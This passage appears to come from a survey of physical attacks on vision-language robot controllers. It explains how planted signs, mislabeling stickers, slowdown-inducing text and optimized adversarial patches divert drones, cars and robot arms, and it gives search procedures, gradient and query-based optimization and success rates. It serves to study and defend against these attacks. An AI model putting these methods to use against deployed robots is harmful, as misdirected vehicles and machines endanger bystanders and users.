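In all these tests, the model answered a question about a still picture. Burbano and colleagues also connected the landing task to AirSim, a flight simulator in which the model's answer determines where the drone goes. One of two neighbouring roofs was clear and the other was covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a sign on the cluttered roof said it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs on the same flight path, even though its height, its viewing angle and the lighting changed during the flight.

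The model's explanation for one of these landings partly explains the result. It described the other roof as one that looked empty but had nothing marking it as safe. The planted sign had therefore also made the clear roof look worse, because that roof lacked a label. A pilot would probably give more weight to the debris, but the model had been asked to find a safe roof, and only one was labeled as safe.

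### Signs fitted to a single view

SceneTAP's attacker knows which picture the robot will take. To measure how much this helps, Burbano and colleagues reran their own search on the landing task with GPT-4o, this time producing a separate sign for each picture.

| Landing signs, GPT-4o | Pictures used in the search | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to a single view | 84.35% | 48.44% |
| Fitted to many views | 72.75% | 71.38% |

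The single-view signs did better on their own pictures and much worse elsewhere. The researchers had set $n$ in the formula to 1, so a sign needed to work only once to get the highest score. Suppose one sign works on a single picture because its colours stand out against that particular roof, and another works on that picture and six others. A search that uses only the first picture scores them equally and may keep either. A search that uses ten pictures, including those seven, scores them 1 and 7. Fitting a sign to many views lowers its success on each, since the best colours for one roof may be poor for the next, but the search discards signs that work only because of a chance feature of one view.

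Even the single-view signs worked on nearly half of the new pictures, compared with none when there was no sign. Part of their effect must come from something that doesn't change with the camera angle, probably the wording.

### How much is wording and how much is colour

UC Santa Cruz reports that the choice of words matters most. A sign's appearance can still decide whether an attack succeeds, as colour seems to in the "Proceed" example, but the researchers do not yet understand why.

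Their ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributed, gives only limited support for this order. To remove the colour search, they ran every phrase on the list in plain colours, whereas the full method can choose its best phrase as well as its colours. The gap between the two therefore includes the benefit of discarding weak phrases, and it probably overstates what colour adds. A cleaner test would vary only the colours of the winning phrase.

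Another of their experiments suggests that fine control of appearance has limited value. With white-box access to InternVL, they kept the text fixed and used the model's internal calculations to find the most helpful changes to the letters' colours, position, rotation and size. They report essentially the same performance as with the black-box search, but they give examples rather than a table of rates.

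The winning phrases had a simpler advantage in that they repeated words from the prompt. For the landing prompt, the model has to select a roof that is safe to land on, and the sign in the flight simulator repeated those words. The CloudTrack prompt is about a police car of the Santa Cruz Police Department, and the text on the decoy named the police and the city. Such a sign supplies an answer in the prompt's own words, even if it contains no order.

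A search may also be unnecessary for a high success rate. The best handwritten note in Samarakoon and colleagues' trials succeeded about as often as CHAI's signs did, although most of the other notes did far worse. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a person with a good idea of what the robot has been asked to do might write a sign nearly as effective as one from an automatic search. A search makes it possible to find such a sign without that knowledge and to check it against many views before printing.

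The search also helps to explain why CHAI's rates are so high, even though Chang and colleagues found that models often don't use text in a scene. The search discards the signs that a model ignores.

### Printed signs and a small robotic car

For the physical test, the researchers parked a second robotic car in the path of the first. The correct command was to stop, and the attack aimed to make the model output a command to proceed. The researchers photographed the scene without a sign in different light, ran the search on those photographs, and printed the resulting signs. They then put a sign on the parked car or beside the route and took new photographs, varying the lighting and the positions of the car and the sign.

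| Sign position | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.28% | 17.40% |
| On the parked car | 87.76% | 54.29% |
| Beside the route | 92.50% | 42.14% |

The printed signs worked on GPT-4o at least as well as the digital ones had in the DriveLM test, despite uneven light and lens distortion. The difference between the two positions is small compared with the reported spread, so it is not evidence that a sign beside the route works better.

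The percentages count the model's answers to photographs, not collisions. UC Santa Cruz reports that the signs overrode the car's navigation, but the percentages don't measure how often this happened. They don't account for a later picture changing the command, for instance, or a distance sensor stopping the car.

The comparison also lacks a neutral sign. For the pictures without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the text, so the attack pictures had both added words and an added object. The object alone seems unlikely to have raised the rate from 4% to 88%, and at the fruit-sorting table a note with a harmless greeting had no effect. Still, a printed sign with irrelevant words would have easily settled the matter.

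In one answer, GPT-4o identified the parked car and noted that driving forward could lead to a collision, but then interpreted the sign as suggesting that going forward was safe. Better obstacle detection would not have prevented that answer, because the model had already found the hazard.

### Signs in other languages

People nearby may notice an English sign that directs a car into a crossing, so Burbano and colleagues tried the DriveLM attack in Chinese, Spanish, and a mixture of Spanish and English. In the examples they show, each sign led the model to choose a left turn while pedestrians were crossing. For the Chinese and Spanish signs, the model's stated reason for turning was that it was obeying a traffic signal.

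These individual examples show that a model can act on a planted sign in several languages. The study gives no success rates by language, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a Chinese sign works as reliably as an English one. How well another language hides the sign's meaning from passers-by depends on the place. Many people in California read Spanish, and English speakers can understand much of a half-English sign. The examples are still evidence against relying on a safeguard that looks only for suspicious English words.

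In another example, the researchers placed the attack in a scene that already contained a real stop sign. GPT-4o proposed a left turn, whereas without the attack it proposed to stop and assess the situation.

### What the attacker has to know

Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the robot's prompt and can query its model, and the search depends on both.

Knowing the prompt seems to matter, because GPT-4 received the robot's exact question and the winning signs reused its words. Burbano and colleagues argue that such prompts often appear in product documentation or leak. They could take the questions for CloudTrack and DriveLM from published research, but a company can keep its own prompt private. An attacker could perhaps still guess enough of it, since the prompt for a drone in trouble will include some version of the question of where it is safe to land. *CHAI* does not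 test how much less often the attack would succeed with a guessed prompt.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, drop this assumption. Their attacker does not know what the user will ask and cannot interact with the robot's system. Where CHAI fixes the question and adds up successes over many pictures, they look for a text $t$ that does well on average over many possible questions $p$:

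$$\max_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x \oplus t, p), y^*)\right].$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is the scene with the text placed in it, $y^*$ is the outcome the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how closely the model's answer matches it. The attacker compares candidate texts offline, keeps those that models read and act on reliably, and chooses a place where the robot's model is likely to detect the sign. Ling and colleagues report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulated environments with ten VLMs, and over 80% with a camera on a real ground vehicle. These results show that a high success rate is possible without the prompt, but the prompt may still help an attacker because the rates cover different tasks and goals from CHAI's.

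Ling and colleagues do let their attacker use public information, such as the name of the model or system, and a name can be useful. In a small experiment, they told each of four models that its name was Nova and asked it to count the stoplights in a picture. The models were more likely to follow text in the picture when it matched the name they had been given.

The need to query the model is another difficulty, because CHAI's transfer results cover new pictures but not new models. In the printed test, for example, the researchers ran the search separately for GPT-4o and InternVL. An attacker who cannot find out which model a robot uses would have to hope that a sign fitted to one model also works on another.

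In these tests, the questions came from DriveLM, whose name suggests a specialised driving model, but the answers came from GPT-4o and InternVL, which are general-purpose models. A model trained on driving might have learned that a piece of paper on another vehicle is not a traffic signal. Or it might follow signs more readily, because driving data is full of signs that drivers must obey. CHAI's results don't show which is true.

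The closest evidence comes from a different kind of attack, which alters images without using readable signs. *ADVEDM* (2025) tested such images on three general VLMs and on Dolphins, a VLM designed for driving decisions. The average success rate was above 70% on one set of 100 road scenes and above 75% on another. Driving-specific training evidently doesn't make a model safe from manipulated images in general, but these images were altered to disturb what a model perceives, so they don't test whether it ignores a sign that it perceives correctly but shouldn't follow.

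## Text that misnames objects or slows the robot down

A typographic attack mislabels an object rather than giving the robot an order. If a note with the word "bottle" lies beside a mug, a robot sent for a bottle may pick up the mug or the note. Other text presents a problem that takes the robot's model so long to work through that it answers too late.

### How a written word can outweigh an object

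CLIP, the model that matches images with text, has two encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a phrase. Its developers trained both on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its own caption would get similar lists. To classify a picture $x$, CLIP compares it with each candidate phrase $c$ by cosine similarity,

$$s(x, c) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(c) \rVert},$$

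where $f$ and $g$ are the two encoders, and chooses the phrase with the highest score. The scores below are invented. They are for two photographs of a mug with a sticky note beside it, one with a blank note and one with the word "bottle" on it.

| Candidate phrase | Blank note | Note with the word "bottle" |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a mug | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| a photo of a bottle | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| a photo of a knife | 0.18 | 0.18 |

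The mug is just as visible in the second photograph, but the written word makes the picture more similar to the phrase about a bottle, probably because web pictures that show a word often have captions containing it. The final gap is only 0.03, but CLIP multiplies its scores by about 100 before converting them to probabilities. The odds in favour of the bottle are therefore $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

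Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) first described the attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, after Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read. In one example, they wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to an iPod and 0.2% to a meerkat.

The list of candidate labels contributes to such results. A picture of an apple with an "iPod" note on it contains both an apple and the word, and CLIP might have scored a phrase describing both higher if the list had included one. But a robot looking for an iPod usually compares what it sees with the name of its target, so it has no such phrase to choose.

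### How far models differ

Researchers have since found the weakness in many other models, although OpenAI, according to The Decoder, regarded it as peculiar to CLIP. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs covering 660 kinds of object. Each photograph shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". Nine people took the photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors. The researchers also copied each photograph and painted over the word in the copy with the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word.

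The handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-style models. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of these models and for several VLMs that answer in text.

| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
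| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Given a choice between the object in a photograph and the word written on a note, OpenAI's CLIP model chose the word in about two out of three photographs. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time. Larger notes caused more mistakes.

The LLaVA models use this same CLIP model as their vision encoder, yet the larger one was right in 85% of cases. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can partly make up for a weak encoder. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that the notes had misled less often brought no clear improvement, and the model's general performance fell. Models with the same architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the photographs with visible words, depending on which collection of images their developers had trained them on.

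These figures suggest that a robot is more vulnerable to misleading text if it identifies objects by CLIP scores alone than if it uses a large VLM. But the test used words unrelated to the object, so GPT-4o's small loss of 2.7 points doesn't show that a more plausible label would have as little effect.

### From a wrong label to a wrong grasp

A robot has several chances to correct a wrong label before its gripper closes. *Not What You Asked For* examined whether it does so, using HomeRobot, a simulated household robot that finds an object, picks it up and carries it to a given place.

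The robot's usual detector, DETIC, doesn't compare images with text the way CLIP does, so stickers don't affect it. The researchers added CLIP to the robot to represent other systems that rely on CLIP. DETIC still outlined each object and measured its position, but CLIP compared a cropped picture of each object with the name of the target. If the highest-scoring object scored above 0.28, the software marked it as the target in a three-dimensional map of the home. A simple program then used the map to steer the robot through four stages: going to the object, picking it up, going to the destination and putting it down.

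The researchers set the threshold at 0.28 because other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and real targets between 0.28 and 0.30. A sticker with the target's name scored in the same range as the target. Raising the threshold would therefore have made the robot miss real targets along with the stickers.

In each trial, the researchers put one sticker with the target's name on a flat surface along the robot's route, nearer to the start than the real object. They used only 59 of the simulator's 1,199 tasks. Without a sticker, the robot had completed 10 of these and had failed only at putting the object down in the other 49. In most of the excluded tasks, it had never found the target.

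The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 trials, or 67.8%. In 37 of those 40, it took the sticker. In the other three, it took a knife that stood in front of the sticker, because the partly hidden sticker was visible in the background of the cropped picture.

| Point in the task | What happened in the 59 trials |
|---|---|
| CLIP compares the sticker with the target's name | 19 attacks failed, apparently because no score passed 0.28 |
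| The robot picks up the object | All 40 remaining errors led to a wrong grasp |
| The robot carries the object to its destination | All 40 wrong objects arrived |
| The robot puts the object down | 7 succeeded and 33 failed |

Once CLIP had mislabeled a sticker, nothing in the system corrected the mistake. The robot had failed at the last stage of the same tasks before the attack, so the 33 failures there were not the result of a safeguard. The map also stored the wrong label, so in several trials the robot saw the sticker early, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then went back to pick it up.

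The researchers placed the stickers at camera height, facing the robot's approach, where it would see them before the real object, although the study describes its conditions as uncontrolled. The simulator also treated an object as grasped if the robot was close enough, without modelling contact, whereas a real gripper might have failed to lift a flat sticker. Because the researchers added the vulnerable part themselves, the 67.8% figure shows how an error spreads through such a system but is little evidence of how many household robots have the weakness.

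They propose three changes but tested none of them. One is to run CLIP again just before the grasp. This would help if the sticker had gone out of view, but in these trials it was still visible, so CLIP would probably have made the same mistake. Another is to accept a label only after the robot has seen the object from several angles, which would stop a sticker that is readable from only one angle. The third is to distrust CLIP's answer wherever text recognition finds print, though many real bottles and boxes have print too. Checking the shape might work better against a bare sticker, because the robot's depth camera could show that the supposed cup was flat.

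### Choosing words that suit the scene

An unrelated word on a sticky note may also look odd to people nearby. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) looks for text that misleads a VLM and seems to belong in the scene.

They first compared four kinds of word by testing LLaVA-1.5-13B on 100 picture-question pairs. If the question is what someone has on their wrist, "bracelet" is a possible answer that fits the picture, while "tattoo" is a possible answer that fits it less well. "Bench" names something in the scene but doesn't answer the question, and a person's name does neither. Words that suited both the question and the scene misled the model most often, and words that suited neither misled it least often.

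They then moved a word across two pictures, 10 pixels at a time, and measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong answer at each position. The effect was greatest when the word was near the object the question was about, such as a towel whose colour the model had to name. Two pictures are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is consistent with the household trials, where the sticker worked only if it fell inside the cropped picture.

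SceneTAP automates both choices. It gives a VLM the picture, the question and the correct answer. The VLM lists the objects relevant to the question and picks a wrong but believable answer, which it shortens if necessary. Other software divides the picture into numbered regions, and the VLM selects one where text would look natural, such as a wall or an existing sign. The VLM also describes how the lettering should look, and an image generator draws it there. For a physical attack, Cao and colleagues print the resulting patch, place it in the real scene and take a new photograph.

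Making the text look natural limits the attacker, because a believable label has to be short and the position that would best mislead the model may be in mid-air or across the object, where no real sign would hang. The attacker also has to know what question the model will be asked.

### Changing a model's answers about a place

In their January 2026 study, Ling and colleagues used printed texts containing orders addressed to the model by name. One of their tasks concerns what the model reports about a place, such as how many traffic lights there are on a street. If the printed text makes that report wrong, a robot that plans from it can make mistakes even if the text doesn't mention movement.

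The offline selection depends on how easy the texts are to read. A language model generates roughly 100 candidates. Software adds each one to pictures of the surroundings, on an ordinary object such as a paper bag, at random sizes and angles. An open model then reads the text in the pictures, and the attacker keeps the candidate that it reads most reliably. To choose a location, the software uses CLIP to estimate which parts of the scene get the most attention over a series of frames, and excludes places that the attacker couldn't reach or lawfully use.

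In a simulated city, the texts changed GPT-4o's answers to questions in 92% of cases and GPT-4o-mini's in only 20%. But GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's output in 92% of planning tasks and 95% of navigation tasks, so a model's resistance in one task doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. The scoring may overstate the effect, because it counted any answer that contained the attacker's chosen word as a success, even if the model mentioned the word only to reject the sign.

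The attack depended heavily on how large the text appeared. In the simulated city, its success rate against GPT-4o was 84% when the object carrying the text took up 5% of the picture, but 8% when it took up 3%. On the real ground vehicle, the rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at 1 metre to 36% at 5 metres. Darkness made little difference, with 95% success at night. At 60 degrees from straight ahead, success rates on the real vehicle were between 3% and 31% across the six models, which contradicts the paper's description of the attack as highly robust to viewing angle.

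The study also gives success rates for languages other than English, which *CHAI* did not report. Chinese, French and Spanish texts worked on GPT-4o in 87% to 88% of cases, compared with 95% for English. On GPT-4 Turbo, they worked in 19% to 24% of cases, compared with 98% for English. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Text that makes the answer late

A VLM writes its answer one token at a time, so its response time grows in proportion to the answer's length. It stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a limit set by the developer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, from July 2026, describes a search for text that makes a model write far more than its task requires.

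The researchers found five kinds of content that tended to make the model's answers longer: numerical problems, requests to design a plan or algorithm, moral dilemmas, encouragement to reflect at length, and complicated rules about the form of the answer. Some of this text includes instructions on how to answer, but it doesn't need to include instructions on where the robot should go. Combining several kinds worked better than using one. A genetic algorithm recombined parts of successful texts and tested the results on Gemma3-27B. To save time, it usually had the model generate only the first 32 tokens of each answer, then checked them for words that tend to precede long answers.

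The researchers measured success by the slowdown ratio, $r = L_{\text{attack}} / L_{\text{clean}}$, where $L_{\text{attack}}$ and $L_{\text{clean}}$ are the times the model takes to answer with and without the added text. They tested the four best texts on 3,000 new road photographs. They also printed a text on A3 paper and placed it about 1.9 metres from a stationary robot's camera.

| Model | Average slowdown, four texts on road photographs | Slowdown with printed text | Added delay exceeded in 5% of attacked cases |
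|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 4.74 times | 29.5 s |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 2.06 times | 69.5 s |
| Gemma3-27B | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 2.03 times | 36.7 s |

A long passage about evening classes left answer times almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times normal, so the amount of text did not cause the slowdown. For one road photograph, the model answered in 8.2 seconds when the image contained this passage and in 47.7 seconds when it contained one of the four attack texts. In the longer answer, the model kept switching between the real scene and the imagined problem, correcting itself each time.

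The size of the slowdown is less certain. In a separate test on 100 photographs, one of the four texts slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75, more than twice the highest average in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The printed test used a single office scene and three repetitions, so Kimi-VL's higher ratio there isn't evidence that printed text works better than digital text.

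Whether a delay is dangerous depends on what the robot does while it waits. The study did not test a moving robot, so the speed in the following example is an assumption. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, and keeps following its last command until a new one arrives. The attack text in the photograph above added $47.7 - 8.2 = 39.5$ seconds, during which the robot would travel another

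$$1 \text{ m/s} \times 39.5 \text{ s} = 39.5 \text{ m}.$$

A much shorter delay could be enough to cause a collision. If the robot photographs an obstacle 12 metres ahead and needs half a metre to brake, the command to stop must arrive within 11.5 seconds. The normal answer takes 8.2 seconds, so a slowdown of just over 1.4 times would make the command arrive too late. Every average slowdown for Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 in the table is larger than that.

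The risk from a delayed answer is greatest for a robot that keeps moving on an old command and has no faster system to stop it. A robot that stands still while its model works would only lose time, and one with a separate distance sensor could brake without waiting for the model. The model normally takes around eight seconds to answer, which is already too slow for emergency braking, so a sensible designer would need such a sensor even if nobody planted a sign.

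The study recommends limiting how long the model can take to answer and using a simpler response when time runs out, but it did not test this. With a 10-second limit and an automatic stop, the delivery robot would come to rest 1.5 metres before the obstacle. An attacker could still use the sign to make it stop repeatedly.

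## Printed patterns that disturb the controller, compared with readable signs

An attacker can also try to disrupt a robot's movements without showing its vision-language-action model (VLA) any text. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, which may look to a person like coloured noise, a table mat or an ordinary picture.

Researchers mostly test patches in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four groups of ten tasks, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Most patch studies count an attack as successful if the robot fails its task, whatever it does instead. Causing any failure is easier than causing a particular wrong answer, which is usually the attacker's aim with a planted sign. The count also includes failures that would have happened without the patch, so comparing task success with and without it is more useful.

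### Computing the pattern

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch called OAPA, which is a grid of 50 by 50 coloured squares. Each square has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the software sets 7,500 numbers. The patch is 25 centimetres across, which makes each square 5 millimetres wide.

The software starts with random colours. It runs the robot's model on a picture of a scene without the patch and on the same picture with it, and compares the results. Some attacks compare the movements themselves, and others measure how close the movement comes to one the attacker has chosen. OAPA compares the internal values $h$ that the model computes just before it produces a movement. One version uses the cosine distance,

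$$D = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{patch}}, h_{\text{clean}}),$$

which is 0 when the two lists of values point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

The gradient of $D$ shows, for each of the 7,500 numbers, whether a small increase would raise or lower $D$, and how strongly. It is a product of three parts:

$$\nabla_p D = \left(\frac{\partial I}{\partial p}\right)^{\top} \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial I}\right)^{\top} \nabla_h D.$$

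From right to left, these give the effect of the internal values on the distance, the effect of the picture $I$ on the internal values, and the effect of the patch colours $p$ on the picture. The middle part depends on the model's parameters, so an attacker needs white-box access to compute it. With that access, one backward calculation through the model gives all 7,500 directions, while testing each number separately would take thousands of runs. The software then changes every colour slightly in the direction that helps the attack and repeats the calculation.

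### Averaging over positions and lighting

A pattern fitted to one picture may stop working when the arm moves or the light changes. Attackers deal with this by expectation over transformation, which means choosing the pattern that does best on average over many random conditions:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,\xi}\left[ D\big(h(C(s, p, \xi)),\, h(s)\big) \right].$$

Here $s$ is a scene at some moment of a task, $\xi$ is a random change to the patch, and $C(s, p, \xi)$ is the picture of the scene with the changed patch in it.

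The method is easy to apply because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. In a made-up example, raising the red value of one square increases $D$ at a rate of 6 in bright light, but reduces it at a rate of 5 in dim light and at a rate of 4 when the patch lies at a slight angle. The average is $-1$, so the software lowers the red value, even though this reduces $D$ in bright light.

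For OAPA, $\xi$ covers the patch's rotation on the table, brightness and contrast. The software also draws the patch in correct perspective for two cameras, including one on the robot's wrist, and hides any part behind an object. Each round uses one scene from each of ten tasks, so 8,000 rounds produce 80,000 patched scenes. Changes in brightness and contrast only partly cover printing errors, such as colours that a printer cannot reproduce, so covering the rest would need further random changes.

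### Attackers who see only the start of a task

Taowen Wang's group presented an early set of patch attacks on VLAs in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (ICCV 2025). The attacker has white-box access and can use pictures from the robot's entire run. Some of the attacks disturb the robot's movements in any way possible, and one steers it towards a movement the attacker chooses. Han, Yao and colleagues reran these attacks on OpenVLA in LIBERO for *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026). The robot completed 76.5% of its tasks without a patch and at most 10.3% with one.

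A different group, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, object that a real attacker cannot watch a run before it has happened. Their attacker sees only the first $K$ frames, between 10 and 40, of tasks that may last 220 to 520 steps. The software first reads the model's attention map, which shows the parts of the picture that the model links most strongly to the instruction, and puts the patch there. It then chooses the colours to maximize

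$$\sum_{t=1}^{K} \left( \sum_{n} d_{n,t}^2 + 12 \cos(v_t, u^*) \right).$$

The distance $d_{n,t}$ is how far the patch shifts the model's attention for object name $n$ in frame $t$. The vector $v_t$ is the direction the arm moves in, and $u^*$ is whichever of 100 random directions would bend the arm's path most sharply. The patch therefore draws the model's attention away from the objects and pushes the arm off its smooth path.

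With this patch and 30 frames, OpenVLA completed 19% of its LIBERO tasks, compared with 41% to 45% under three of the 2025 attacks restricted to the same frames. Hume, a VLA with a different design, completed about 16% under the new attack. There are no matching measurements without a patch, but the 76.5% that Han and colleagues found for OpenVLA gives a rough baseline.

The attacker in this study no longer needs to know the future but still needs information from inside the model. In the simulator, the patch appears immediately after the last observed frame, even though computing it took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor and a person would then have to print it. A real attacker would more likely watch the robot do a task once and put the patch out before the robot repeats it.

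Wang and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a ROKAE industrial arm that OpenVLA controlled. The patch was 18 centimetres square and stood on a rigid support, roughly facing the overhead camera. In 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between two bowls. This is the best real-robot measurement among these studies, but the researchers did not test a meaningless pattern of the same size. Such a pattern can also confuse a robot, as the OAPA tests show, so part of the drop may have come from having any unfamiliar patch in view.

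### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Han and colleagues designed DURA to produce a patch that people would overlook and that an attacker could compute without the controller's parameters. DURA adds noise to an ordinary picture, then restores it with a diffusion model, which produces realistic pictures by removing noise in many small steps. After each step, DURA nudges the picture towards one that makes the robot perform a chosen action, such as standing still. The diffusion model keeps the result close to a realistic image.

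With white-box access, the gradient supplies the nudge. Without it, DURA estimates the direction by trial. It makes $K$ random changes $\epsilon_k$ to the picture's compressed form and asks the VLA for a movement each time. The loss $L_k$ measures how far that movement is from the attacker's choice, and the estimate is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (L_k - b)\,\epsilon_k,$$

where $b$ is a reference value such as the average loss. Changes that made matters worse for the attacker get a positive weight, and the software moves the picture in the opposite direction. With 2,048 queries in each of 100 rounds, one patch takes 204,800 queries.

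The table shows the percentage of LIBERO tasks that two VLAs completed.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary picture, not optimized | 60.5 | 79.2 |
| DURA patch, white-box | 0 | 0 |
| DURA patch, black-box | 14.0 | 0 |

An ordinary picture in the scene lowered OpenVLA's task completion rate by 16 percentage points, so not every failure with a patch is due to the optimization. The paper's results for "physical" patches also come from LIBERO. These patches are called physical because they were computed on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots. In the black-box test, the attacked model completed 20.7% of tasks with these patches present.

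DURA gives the attacker some control, but only to make the robot repeat one chosen movement. OpenVLA's movements matched the chosen one in 82% of steps with the white-box patch and 67% with the black-box patch, compared with 25% without a patch. These patches make the arm freeze or keep moving forward, whereas a readable note can name a different basket.

In a demonstration on a real Franka arm, the robot stopped when someone put the printed patch in view, resumed its task when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. The study gives no success rate for this demonstration. It used image-quality scores, such as edge sharpness, to measure how natural the patches look, and did not test whether people noticed them.

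The attack requires 204,800 exact outputs from the model, which is a serious obstacle. To get them, an attacker would need a copy of the model or a service that returns its movements, and the maker of a commercial robot may offer neither.

### One patch for several policies

OAPA removes that obstacle by computing the patch on a model the attacker has and using it on others. Liu and colleagues computed their patch on FastWAM, a world action model (a robot controller that also learns to predict how a scene will change). They then tested it on two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and on two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, without querying any of them while computing the patch. The table gives average task success in per cent over 400 LIBERO runs per condition, with the patch under an object the robot had to move.

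| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | OAPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to compute the patch) | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 |

The optimized colours cause much of the damage to every policy. Position also matters a lot. When the researchers moved a second version of the patch from under the object to elsewhere on the table, FastWAM's success rose from 35% to between 76% and 85%. A random pattern under the object harmed FastWAM more than the optimized one did in other places.

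An attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles by choosing where to place the patch, but can't choose what the robot does instead. In six tasks with two objects to move, the researchers put the patch under the second object. The robot completed only 17 of 600 runs across the two versions of the patch, but it handled the first object correctly in nearly nine out of ten failed runs.

All five policies were tested in the same simulated benchmark, with the same tasks and camera positions. The result is good evidence that a patch can transfer between model designs, but not that it would work on an unfamiliar robot in another building. The effect of an older transferable attack, UPA-RFAS, has varied with the test conditions. In tests by Han and colleagues, π0-FAST failed 26% of its tasks with a UPA-RFAS patch and 21% with an ordinary picture. When Liu and colleagues put such a patch under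 the target object, π0 failed 51% of its tasks, compared with 24% for a random pattern. Either the patch's position or the change of policy could explain the larger gap. Liu and colleagues also report that printed OAPA patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no figures.

### Errors that outlast the patch

Removing a patch gives the robot a clean picture again, but its arm stays wherever the bad movements have put it. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often a robot recovers from that position.

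Researchers tested OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO, using software to paste a patch covering 5% of the picture into both camera views. When the patch stayed in view throughout, success on the Long tasks fell from 91% to 9%. In the main experiment, they removed the patch after a while and had the robot continue with clean pictures. They compared these runs with others where they had disturbed the robot in different ways. All versions of a run had the same number of steps left. LIBERO's standard snapshot of a run omits details such as the gripper's internal command, so they stored these too and checked that a restarted run repeated exactly.

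The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot still finished its task after two seconds of disturbance, counted from the first clear effect of the patch.

| Disturbance before the clean pictures returned | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Random pattern | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| Movement errors as large as the patch's, in random directions | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Movement errors as large as the patch's, in one constant direction | 87.0 | 85.4 |
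| Adversarial patch | 36.2 | 39.3 |

The immediate cause of the difference is the changed position of the robot and the objects, since the patch was gone and the model's parameters were the same in every run. Successful demonstrations may include few of the odd positions that a patch leads the robot into, so for a robot trained on them, one error can lead to another. On the Long tasks, the arm spent an average of 8.9 steps in contact with its surroundings after the adversarial patch, compared with 0.5 steps in undisturbed runs. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, so it might have finished some of them with more time.

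Wu and colleagues say they don't know why these positions are so much worse than the others. The errors the patch caused pointed in a fairly steady direction, which could have carried the arm further off course than random errors. But the robot usually recovered from errors in one constant direction, so steadiness alone doesn't explain the gap. The researchers tested one type of patch, only in simulation.

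The Franka arm's quick recovery fits this account. That patch made the arm stand still, so the arm was probably close to where it had stopped when the patch disappeared.

A defence therefore has to act quickly. Wu and colleagues trained the model further on states that patches had caused, then switched to the retrained version during an attack, with new patches still in view. On the Long tasks, the retrained model finished 47% of runs when it took over after 0.4 seconds and 21% when it took over after two seconds. The original model finished 8%. Ordinary training on pictures with patches helped about as much.

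### Why a patch did poorly against a drone's planner

Burbano and colleagues, whose CHAI signs diverted drones and cars, also computed a patch for their drone-landing task. They used white-box access to LLaVA-V1.6, a small open VLM, to search for colours that would make it choose the crowded roof. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the rate of wrong choices from 0% to 10%. A patch covering 64% raised it to 40%, but nobody could hide a pattern that large.

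They give two reasons why the patch had little effect. The model processes the whole scene, so a small patch is only a minor part of its input. The model also describes the buildings and people step by step before it answers, but they had optimized the patch only to change the final answer. A sign can affect those intermediate steps because the model can use its words as evidence about the roof.

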